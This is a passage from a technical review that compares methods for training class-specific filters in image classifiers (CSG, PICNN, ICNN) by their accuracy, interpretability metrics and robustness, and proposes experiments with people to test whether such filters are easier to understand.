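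The comparison on the six animals doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gates. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, but Liang and colleagues froze the standard network up to the second of its four main stages and the CSG network up to the third, so the CSG network had fewer layers it could adapt. The CIFAR-10 figures are also inconsistent. An appendix on adversarial attacks gives accuracies of 88.03% for standard training and 88.85% for CSG, about three points lower than the main results, for what it describes as the same models. CSG is slightly ahead in both sets of results.

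Guo and colleagues claim in their abstract that PICNN has "higher or comparable discrimination power" relative to standard networks. Their results support this for tasks with up to ten classes. PICNN was more accurate in 13 of the 22 comparisons on these tasks, which used ten networks, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in one. (They count 14 wins in 21 experiments, which doesn't match their tables.) On CIFAR-10, the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.3 points for VGG-11 to +0.6 for MobileNetV2. They were larger on the six animals, from −1.7 for AlexNet to +3.7 for VGG-11.

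PICNN made 13% more errors than standard training on CIFAR-100 and 17% more on TinyImageNet, so "comparable" is not a good description of its accuracy on these two larger datasets. Guo and colleagues discuss these results only as evidence of better interpretability, and then conclude that PICNN keeps its discrimination power.

None of the main accuracy results for the three methods include repeated runs or intervals. Liang and colleagues trained 20 CSG networks on CIFAR-10 to study the gates, so they could have reported how much accuracy varied, but they give a single accuracy figure.

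An experiment by Leavitt and Morcos gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between runs. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they trained 20 ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The average accuracy was 51.57%, and the 95% interval for that average was ±0.18, which implies that two single runs typically differ by about half a point. By that standard, most of the small gains and losses in the table could be chance. PICNN's losses on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are too large to be chance, and CSG's loss on ImageNet probably is too.

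### Two measurements of CSG on CIFAR-10

Chance can't explain the disagreement over CSG on CIFAR-10 either. Liang and colleagues found a gain of 0.2 points, and Guo and colleagues a loss of 12.2. The two groups used quite different set-ups:

| Setting | Liang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Filters in the last convolutional layer | 64 | 128 |
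| Initial weights | random | trained on ImageNet |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum | Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Images per batch | 256 | 128 |
| Epochs | 200 | 200 |
| Gated epochs | one in three | not stated |
| Budget for the gates | about one class per filter | not stated |

The right-hand column gives Guo and colleagues' default settings. They don't say whether they changed any of them for CSG.

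None of the known differences is a convincing explanation by itself. Liang and colleagues say that ResNet-50s and ResNet-101s trained on CIFAR-10 also supported their conclusions, though they give no figures. This counts against the idea that CSG works only in tiny networks. They also used ImageNet weights and Adam for the six animals without losing accuracy, but for that task they delayed the gates and used a much higher learning rate in gated epochs than in standard ones. Applying CSG to a pretrained network with one learning rate throughout would be a different procedure.

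The other two reruns suggest a problem specific to this experiment. On STL-10, which also has ten classes, CSG lost only 0.7 points with the same type of network. If CSG inherently lost 12 points with ten classes, a similar loss should have appeared there. An unsuitable setting or a failed run seems more likely, but the papers don't report enough to tell. Guo and colleagues omit the gate budget, loss weights and schedule for their rerun, and Liang and colleagues give no result for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both groups have published code, so a third group could train CSG on a ResNet-18 from both starting points, with several seeds each.

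### Changing selectivity directly

ICNN, CSG and PICNN each change several things at once, such as the architecture, the training schedule and the number of loss terms. Leavitt and Morcos isolated class selectivity more cleanly by using the selectivity term described earlier, which rewards selective filters when its weight $\alpha$ is positive and penalises them when it is negative. They applied it to ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet and to ResNet-20s and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 seeds for each setting.

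Penalising selectivity often did not reduce accuracy. For the ResNet-18, setting $\alpha$ to −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Beyond about −3.5, accuracy dropped below that level. Removing 60% of the ResNet-20's selectivity had no effect on its accuracy, and removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two points. VGG-16 lost half a point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original value.

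Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, and the drop was significant in all three networks even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest value tested. The ResNet-20 lost five points at $\alpha = 0.7$, and the ResNet-18 fell to about 25% accuracy at $\alpha = 5$. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that standard training produces about as much selectivity as a network can tolerate.

Leavitt and Morcos checked several less interesting explanations for the loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity in the ResNet-20 left many filters that never fired, which might have reduced accuracy by making the network smaller. They therefore switched to an activation function that lets a fraction of each negative value through. All the filters then fired, but accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether filters had become selective by staying silent for most images. When the ResNet-20 had lost five points of accuracy,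 most of its filters still responded to more than 80% of images.

In the opposite experiment, which penalized selectivity, a network could have moved its selectivity into mixtures of filters, like $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the earlier example. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest selectivity. Across the whole network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity into mixtures. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so layers near the output evidently keep directions that separate the classes even when individual filters don't line up with them.

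### Comparing selectivity with mutual information

These results are a warning for CSG and PICNN, but class selectivity, unlike mutual information, depends only on a filter's average responses. For example, a filter that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. If it responds with exactly 3 to every cat and exactly 1 to every other image, it identifies cats perfectly and has the maximum one-versus-rest information. If its responses vary widely around those averages, they may carry very little information about cats, but its selectivity is still 0.5.

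A reward for selectivity would push the steady filter's response to other classes from 1 towards 0, which adds no information about cats and may remove differences among the other classes that the network could have used. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a filter with some information about many classes scores low. They chose it partly because it has a usable gradient. As a check, they also measured precision, the share of a filter's most activating images that belong to a single class. Precision mostly changed in the same direction as the index, though less consistently in the ResNet-20 under large rewards.

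The other main difference is which layers the methods act on. Leavitt and Morcos's term averages over all convolutional layers, including early ones whose edge and texture detectors ought to serve many classes, whereas CSG and PICNN target the last one. An additional experiment came closer to this by applying the term only to the final three layers. Penalising selectivity there helped much less than penalising it in all layers. The ResNet-18 gained less than half a point at best, and the ResNet-20 became less accurate. Selectivity therefore seems to be more useful in late layers than in early ones, as one would expect so close to a class-specific output. However, directly rewarding it in the final three layers still lowered accuracy immediately in both ResNets.

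One likely reason CSG and PICNN keep their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is that they don't reward selectivity for its own sake. Their gated paths have to classify images correctly, so specialisation is rewarded only if it helps the classifier. By contrast, the index rewards a filter's selectivity for any class, even one that many other filters already cover. CSG and PICNN may also change selectivity by less, but neither paper reports the index, and Leavitt and Morcos don't report the MIS, so checking this would require measuring both on the same networks. Experiments by Ghader and colleagues in 2026 also suggest that class-specific filters needn't reduce accuracy with ten classes. Two loss terms that encouraged such filters raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 0.9 points.

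The effect may also depend on when filters are selective. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked selectivity during training. In early and intermediate layers, it rose sharply in the first few epochs, fell in the next few, and then returned to a level typical of each layer. Removing single class-selective neurons from these layers did much more damage during the early peak than later. The paper concludes that such neurons help a network start learning, and that those in a trained network are a remnant of that phase.

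This qualifies the title of the earlier paper, because selectivity that a finished network hardly needs may have been useful early in training. It applies less directly to ICNN and PICNN, which start from pretrained networks, already past the first few epochs, and mainly change late layers.

### Accuracy under attack

The methods also differ in how they affect adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on images slightly altered to make the network fail. Liang and colleagues tried two attacks that use only the network's predicted probabilities. Changing a single pixel succeeded 14% of the time against a standard ResNet-20 and 2% against a CSG network. A search over small local changes succeeded 15% and 2% of the time, respectively. The researchers don't say how many images they attacked.

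They also trained a separate classifier to detect altered images from the network's activations. With 2,000 training images per class, its error rate fell from 4.08% to 3.25% for one common attack and also fell for the other two. These figures are averages over five runs.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for ICNN. They measured how much an attacker had to distort an image to fool networks that separate birds from random images, and ordinary networks were usually more robust. They attribute this to ICNN's filters encoding object parts and ignoring textures. CSG's filters have no such restriction, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups also used different attacks, tasks and networks, so their results don't show whether class-specific filters in general make a network more or less robust.

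### Why accuracy might fall with many classes

The evidence that accuracy losses grow with the number of classes is thin. It consists of two PICNN results and one CSG result, all with ResNet-18s. The pattern doesn't hold across methods, since CSG lost less with 1,000 classes than PICNN did with 100. Datasets with more classes are also harder in other ways, and accuracy can fall more easily from a baseline of 62% than from one of 95%. Still, PICNN's losses are large enough to need an explanation, and there are at least three.

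Reserving each filter for a single class takes about as many filters as classes, but CSG's ImageNet network had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. At least 488 classes therefore had to share filters or go without a reserved one. The classifier could use all the filters during the standard epochs, which may be why accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

PICNN may not have had a shortage of filters. Guo and colleagues write that they used 12.8 filters for each class, which means 128 for CIFAR-10. If they kept that ratio for the larger datasets, they used 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for TinyImageNet. If they kept the 512 filters of an ordinary ResNet-18, the ratio fell to 5.1 for CIFAR-100 and 2.6 for TinyImageNet. They don't say which they did, and one of their examples, with 20 filters for six animals, doesn't follow the 12.8 ratio. They tested other ratios only on CIFAR-10, where accuracy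 wasn't a problem, and found that PICNN kept its advantages over standard training at all of them.

ICNN's results show that accuracy can fall even without a shortage of filters. To recognise one animal, AlexNet had 256 filters in its top layer and the VGG networks had 512, yet all of them became less accurate.

Matching filters to single classes can lose features that classes share. A filter for striped fur can help to recognise both tigers and zebras, and it learns from the images of both. If training pushes it towards tigers, the network needs another filter for zebras, and each filter has fewer images to learn from. With more classes, there are more shared features to lose. Consistent with this, Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising selectivity raised accuracy with 200 classes but not with ten. But those experiments also used different networks, and most of the gain disappeared when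 the penalty applied only to the last three layers.

A shortage of training images per class can't fully explain why reserved filters do worse on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. But STL-10 also has only 500 labelled training images per class, and PICNN was at least as accurate as standard training there in five of six networks. If sharing matters, it is probably because there are many similar classes to tell apart. Neither paper tests this, for instance by checking whether the additional errors fall mainly between similar classes.

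PICNN weights its interpretation pathway twice as heavily as ordinary classification ($\lambda = 2$). Varying this weight between 0 and 10 hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Guo and colleagues report no such test on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

There is reason to expect a different result with 200 classes. While the network's predictions are still poor, the pseudo-label often selects the wrong cluster, and the interpretation pathway then trains that cluster's filters to recognise an image of another class. The network will probably make this mistake more often and for longer with 200 classes than with ten, and $\lambda = 2$ doubles the effect. A smaller $\lambda$, or one that grows from zero as the predictions improve, might avoid some of the loss of accuracy.

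CSG has a similar problem with its schedule. One epoch in three was gated, so the CSG network had about 80 standard epochs on ImageNet, while its baseline had 120. Some of the 1.9-point gap may be due to less training on the task both networks are tested on. A CSG run of 180 epochs, about 120 of them standard, would show how much.

Unsuitable settings are the easiest explanation to test and have the clearest gap in the evidence, so it makes sense to start by repeating the $\lambda$ test on CIFAR-100. If no value of $\lambda$ keeps both the accuracy and the class-specific filters, the next step would be to train on 10, 25, 50 and 100 of the dataset's classes, once with a fixed number of filters per class and once with a fixed total. An accuracy loss that appears only with the fixed total would point to a shortage of filters. If the loss grows with the number of classes in both cases, shared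 features would be the more likely cause.

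## Whether a class-specific filter is easier to understand

A loss of accuracy is easier to accept if people understand the network better in return. The argument that they will has three steps:

1. A person can name a filter that responds to only one class.
2. A person can follow a decision that the network makes from named filters.
3. The network is therefore more interpretable.

The MIS and the ablation tests measure only how well filters match classes. Even if a filter matched its class perfectly, the class name could be a useless or wrong description of the filter, and the network's decision could still be hard to follow.

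### What a class name adds

"The ship filters fired" is a poor explanation of why a network classified an image as a ship. A perfect ship filter fires exactly when the network ought to predict a ship, so its name just repeats the output. The name also doesn't distinguish the ship filters from each other. In CSG's CIFAR-10 networks, each class had about six filters to itself, and all the ship filters would have the same name even if one responded to hulls, another to masts and a third to the sea.

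Parts and attributes make better names for filters. If the explanation is "because the hull filter and the mast filter fired", the person can look for a hull and a mast in the image. A hull filter can still be class-specific, since few things other than ships have hulls.

ICNN aims for names of this kind, with a loss that pushes each filter towards one part of one class. To test whether it succeeds, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* compares the filters' activation maps with parts that people had marked in the images. One of its two measures comes from Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for finding out what the filters of a trained network detect. For each filter, the procedure is as follows:

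1. Collect the filter's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. In each image, keep the positions above the threshold and enlarge them to the size of the image. This gives the region $S_f$ that the filter responds to.
3. Compare this region with the outline $S_k$ of a part, such as the head, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

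$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_f \cap S_k|}{|S_f \cup S_k|}$$

This ratio is called intersection over union. If the filter's region has 2,000 pixels, the head has 3,000 and they share 1,000, together they cover 4,000 pixels and the overlap is 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted any overlap above 0.04 as a match. Zhang, Wu and Zhu required more than 0.2, because they thought parts needed a stricter criterion than colours or textures. For each part, they calculated the share of images in which the filter matched it. The highest of these shares is the filter's part interpretability.

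The other measure, location instability, is how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark, such as the centre of the head, varies between images. Each distance is divided by the image's diagonal, and the instability is the standard deviation of the results. Lower values are better, because a filter that always detects the shoulder should peak at a fairly constant distance from the head.

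The table gives averages for networks that recognise one animal, with standard training first and ICNN second.

| Network | Part interpretability, VOC | Instability, 30 ImageNet animals | Instability, VOC | Instability, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 / 0.654 | 0.146 / 0.091 | 0.140 / 0.088 | 0.150 / 0.070 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 / 0.708 | 0.147 / 0.090 | 0.141 / 0.088 | 0.148 / 0.065 |
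| VGG-S | 0.257 / 0.390 | 0.145 / 0.090 | 0.139 / 0.089 | 0.148 / 0.073 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 / 0.770 | 0.144 / 0.085 | 0.139 / 0.096 | 0.137 / 0.076 |

With ICNN, the average VGG-16 filter matches its best part in 77% of images instead of about half. Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal, and fell only for VGG-S on sheep. It also rose in all six comparisons of networks that tell several animals apart, for example from 0.723 to 0.897 for VGG-16 with the softmax loss. VGG-16's instability fell from 0.144 to 0.085, which would be a drop from 46 to 27 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

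These are large improvements, but the measures are lenient. A region almost five times as large as the head still counts as a match if it contains the whole head. Each filter's score uses only the part it matches most often, so a filter that matches the head in 80% of images and the legs in 60% scores 0.8, even though "head" would only partly describe it. Location instability uses only the 100 images with the strongest activations for each filter and landmark, so weaker responses to other things don't affect it.

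Those problems apply to both kinds of network, but the mask gives ICNN an advantage. Zhang, Wu and Zhu calculated part interpretability from the masked maps, which had already lost any activations far from the peak. Ordinary networks have no mask, so their maps keep these stray activations. Some of the gain may therefore come from trimming the maps and not from better filters. The group's later experiments suggest the same for location stability, since the peaks were about equally stable with the mask alone.

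The names may also be less informative than one would expect from the scores. In Zhang, Wu and Zhu's visualisations, ICNN's filters usually responded to animals' heads. The VGG networks have 512 filters in the top layer, while the annotations divide a cat into only five parts: head, torso, front legs, back legs and tail. Naming the filters after these parts would still be more informative than calling all 512 "cat", but at least 100 would have to share one name, and probably many more would be called "head".

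### A ship filter that detects water

A class name can also misdescribe what a filter detects. Most photos of ships show water, so a filter that detects water predicts ships well. If there are ten equally frequent classes, and water is visible in 90% of the ship images and 2% of the others, an on-off filter for water carries 0.222 nats of information about ships, about two thirds of the 0.325 nats for a perfect ship detector. The average filter in Guo and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 scores only 0.191. The water filter's class selectivity is 0.96 out of 1, and removing it would mainly harm ship recognition.

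By all these measures it is a ship filter, but it responds to water rather than ships. It will fire for a frog in a pond and stay off for a ship in a dry dock. Someone who knows it as the "water filter" can predict both errors, but the name "ship filter" would not help them predict either. Ji and colleagues warn that the intermediate values of a network may encode spurious correlations unless something in the design prevents it. Tying filters to class labels doesn't prevent it here, because water is correlated with the ship label.

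To tell the two filters apart, one has to check where in the image they respond. Liang and colleagues did this for CSG with ResNet-152s trained on six animals. They enlarged each filter's activation map to the size of the image, kept the positions above a threshold, and measured the overlap with the outline of the whole animal. They also tried two other kinds of map. One shows which pixels most affect a filter's activation, and the other combines all the filters into a heat map for the predicted class. These are the results for cats:

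| Map | Mean overlap, standard / CSG | Images above a minimum overlap, standard / CSG |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that affect one filter | 0.257 / 0.288 | 71% / 80% (minimum 0.2) |
| Activation map of one filter | 0.382 / 0.467 | 70% / 86% (minimum 0.3) |
| Heat map from all filters | 0.368 / 0.403 | 78% / 84% (minimum 0.3) |

CSG did better on almost all the animals. Liang and colleagues explain that a class-specific filter responds more strongly to the relevant region and less to the background.

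The threshold could also explain this. Liang and colleagues describe it as keeping the top 30% of a filter's activations over the whole test set. A cat filter activates strongly mostly in images of cats, so it marks a larger area in those images than a filter that fires for all six animals.

Suppose a cat fills 60% of its image. A filter that fires at random places, equally often for every animal, marks 30% of the image. On average, 18% of the image is both marked and cat, and 72% is marked, cat or both, so the overlap score is 0.18/0.72, or 0.25. A second filter that also fires at random places, but only for cats, might mark 90% of each cat image. Its overlap score is 0.54/0.96, or 0.56, which is more than double the first filter's score even though the second filter is no better at locating the cat.

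The test was also unlikely to reveal filters that detect backgrounds, because Liang and colleagues had cropped the images to the animals. They froze different numbers of layers in the two networks, so the gates may not be the only cause of the difference. Placing the animals on new backgrounds would test more directly what the filters detect.

### Following a decision

Each class score is a weighted sum of activations, so a person can rank the filters by how much they contributed, whether or not the filters are class-specific. The list is long and most of its entries are ambiguous when the filters are entangled, but if each filter ideally matched one class, a few filters labeled "ship" would account for the whole ship score.

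That list is shorter, but it can leave out what the person wanted to know. Suppose a network has one filter for wheels, which fires for cars and trucks, and another for loading beds. We could explain why it classified an image as a truck by saying it detected wheels and a loading bed. A strict one-class code would need separate filters for car wheels and truck wheels. The explanation would no longer show that cars and trucks both have wheels, or that the loading bed distinguished the truck from a car.

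The MIS doesn't distinguish useful sharing from entanglement. With ten classes, an on-off filter for wheels that fires for cars and trucks scores 0.186 nats, and so does one that fires for frogs and planes, though only the wheel filter has an obvious name. Liang and colleagues let similar classes share filters, and they count it as an advantage of CSG that the gates show which classes are similar. Zhang, Wu and Zhu did not cover filters for parts that several classes share, which they left to future work.

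The explanation also covers only the last convolutional layer. In CSG's ResNet-20, each filter in that layer computes its response from 64 maps in the layer below, and the loss has no term for making those maps readable. Liang and colleagues point out that backpropagation trains all the layers together to disentangle the last one. This should give the last layer better inputs, but people may still be unable to read them. Similarly, ICNN's loss covers only the top two convolutional layers.

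This doesn't matter much when the network is right. But when it classifies a truck as a ship, a person who knows that a ship filter fired still doesn't know whether the filter responded to the truck's shape, a blue background or something else.

### Separating shared concepts from mixed ones

The layer below can help distinguish a filter for wheels from one for both frogs and planes. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use that layer to find polysemantic filters, which have several unrelated meanings, and split them after training.

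They start with filters that contribute substantially to the scores of two or more classes. For each class, they calculate how much, on average, every filter in the layer below contributes to each filter's activation. If the lists of contributions for two classes are similar, the filter probably detects one concept that the classes share, such as a feature common to several breeds of dog. If the cosine similarity of the lists is below 0.5, they treat the filter as polysemantic.

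In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one filter responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. This is the paper's main example, and its similarity of 0.47 is only just below the cutoff of 0.5. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, and Hesse and colleagues say other settings still need testing.

The split keeps the network's output unchanged. Suppose the filter's activation is $a + b + s$, where $a$ comes from inputs that matter mainly for clocks, $b$ from inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers and $s$ from all the others. Hesse and colleagues replace the filter with three new ones:

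$$f_1 = a + s, \qquad f_2 = b + s, \qquad f_3 = s$$

The next layer receives $f_1 + f_2 - f_3$, which equals $a + b + s$. The third filter is needed because the first two both include $s$.

Hesse and colleagues used new images to test the split on every filter in the layer that met their criterion. For images of the first class, the first new filter averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged −9%. For images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The third filter's activation was close to zero for both classes, so a person can mostly ignore it.

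Unlike CSG and PICNN, this method needs no retraining, loses no accuracy and leaves shared concepts alone. But it finds candidates by comparing classes, so it can't detect a filter that responds to both the heads and the legs of cats, the kind of mixture ICNN was meant to prevent. It wouldn't flag the water filter either, because that filter has only one meaning. Hesse and colleagues also limited their experiments to pairs of concepts in one late layer.

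*DUNE*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, needs no class labels because it clusters a unit's strongest activations. It could separate heads from legs within one class, if different inputs drive the two responses. In the main test, on the image transformer DINOv2, it split each unit into about eight on average. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but fell by two to seven percentage points with most of the sparse autoencoders tested, a popular alternative that learns an approximate decomposition.

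One measure in that test roughly indicates how good a unit's name is. It assigns each unit a single concept and scores how well that concept predicts the unit's activation over all the images, including those that activate it weakly. The score rose from 10.5 for the original units to 34.1 for the new ones. However, the method splits each unit separately, so a person would have many more units to read, and some may be duplicates that represent the same concept.

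### Attributes in place of classes

Another approach is to train the network to predict attributes that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A concept bottleneck model does this, then predicts the class from those attributes alone. Its training images need attribute labels, which class-specific methods do not require.

*Towards more holistic interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) combines such a model with the loss that Shen and colleagues developed for ICCNN, which trains the filters in each group to respond alike. Each group then helps to predict attributes instead of classes. On photos of 200 bird species, adding the grouping raised class accuracy from 60.8% to 66.2% and attribute accuracy from 92.2% to 92.9%.

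Huang and colleagues write that each group corresponds to a specific concept. That can't be literally true for the bird images, because there were only 16 groups for 112 attributes. The attributes describe 15 parts of the bird, so each group could at best stand for one part.

With attributes, a person can both follow a decision and correct it. If the model mistakes a yellow bill for a black one, someone can enter the right colour and see whether the predicted species changes. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the predicted attributes with the correct ones, the accuracy of the plain concept bottleneck model approached 100%. When they used wrong ones, it fell almost to zero, so the model's decisions do depend on the attributes. A similar correction makes little sense for filters named after classes, because setting the ship filter to fire amounts to giving the network the answer.

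Attribute predictions can also rely on the background, as the ship filter relied on water. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving the birds in 200 images to unrelated backgrounds.

| | Class accuracy, original / new background | Attribute accuracy, original / new background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck model | 55.5% / 22.5% | 92.7% / 88.2% |
| With grouped filters | 58.0% / 31.5% | 93.8% / 88.7% |

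The model with grouped filters kept more of its class accuracy, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that its concepts are better tied to the birds themselves. The attribute accuracies don't support this explanation, because they fell slightly more with the grouping than without it. Average attribute accuracy may be too coarse to reveal the difference, since a few wrong attributes can change the predicted species. Both models lost a large part of their class accuracy, so the background still influenced them even though their intermediate steps had clear names.

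The same test would work for CSG and PICNN. If a filter assigned to ships stopped firing when the ships were moved onto sand, "ship" would be the wrong label for it.

### Useful without being understood

Class-specific filters can be useful even if they are no easier to understand. For example, CSG gave lower error rates in detecting adversarial images. In the early layers, such an image still resembles its original class, but in the late layers it resembles the class the attacker wants. Liang and colleagues expected this mismatch to be easier to spot if the late layers were more clearly organised by class.

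Their detector was a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which used the average activations from every convolutional layer. It did better with the CSG network at all three sizes of training set, but some of the difference could be noise, since the standard network's error rate for one attack went from 5.03% to 6.20% and then to 4.08% as the training set grew. A random forest doesn't need names for the filters, so the result is evidence that the activations are well organised but leaves open whether a person can make sense of them.

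Another use is to change what a network predicts by strengthening chosen filters. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores statistics about each part of a network and answers questions such as "which filters encode dog?". They tested it on a small 224-filter CNN trained on CIFAR-10. The system records the three classes most strongly associated with each filter, and the top one is the filter's primary class.

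For each of the 90 pairs of source and target classes, Chouman and colleagues picked eight filters associated with the target class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. An edit counted as a success if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. The success rate was 76.3% when they chose only filters whose primary class was the target, 58.9% when they ranked filters by selectivity without this rule, and 6.7% when they chose filters at random.

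The failures mostly involved similar classes, whose filters overlapped. Setting the chosen filters to zero also lowered accuracy on the class by 38.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for random filters.

These results are good evidence that a filter's main class is worth knowing, even in a network that wasn't trained to have class-specific filters. They don't show that the filter detects the object, because strengthening a water filter would also push the prediction towards ships and count as a success. Multiplying activations by 30 or more also takes the network far outside its normal range. Chouman and colleagues acknowledge that one top concept is inadequate for describing a filter with several meanings.

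### Tests with people

Calling the network more interpretable is a claim about people, but neither the ICNN paper nor the CSG paper reports an experiment in which people tried to understand the filters. Zhang, Wu and Zhu used human annotations, but a formula decided whether a filter matched a part. Liang and colleagues relied on the MIS, the similarity of filter weights and the localisation tests.

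The newer methods also depend mainly on indirect measures. Hesse and colleagues used activations and example images. *DUNE* used three vision-language models to judge whether the images that activate a unit belong together, but acknowledges that such measures may not fully capture whether a unit represents a single concept that people would recognise.

Chouman and colleagues recruited 15 people, from beginners to experts, who gave 612 ratings of the system's conversations about the networks. The ratings covered qualities such as comprehensibility and usefulness and averaged above 4 out of 5. However, a person could find an answer about a filter clear and useful without being able to predict what the filter would do.

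A good way to test names would be to show people the images that most strongly activate a filter, then ask which of two new images activates it more. Both new images should show the same class. Otherwise, people could get the right answer for a ship filter by choosing the ship, and the experiment would only measure class-specificity again. With two ships, they would have to know whether the filter responds to the hull, the mast or the water.

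A similar experiment could test whether people can follow the network's decisions. Participants would see which filters contributed to a prediction, but not the predicted class or any class names for the filters. They would then guess what the network predicts after a specific change to the image, such as a new background. The experiment should compare networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy, one with standard training and one with class-specific filters. Adding a network with filters for parts or attributes would show whether the class labels help or whether people need more descriptive names.
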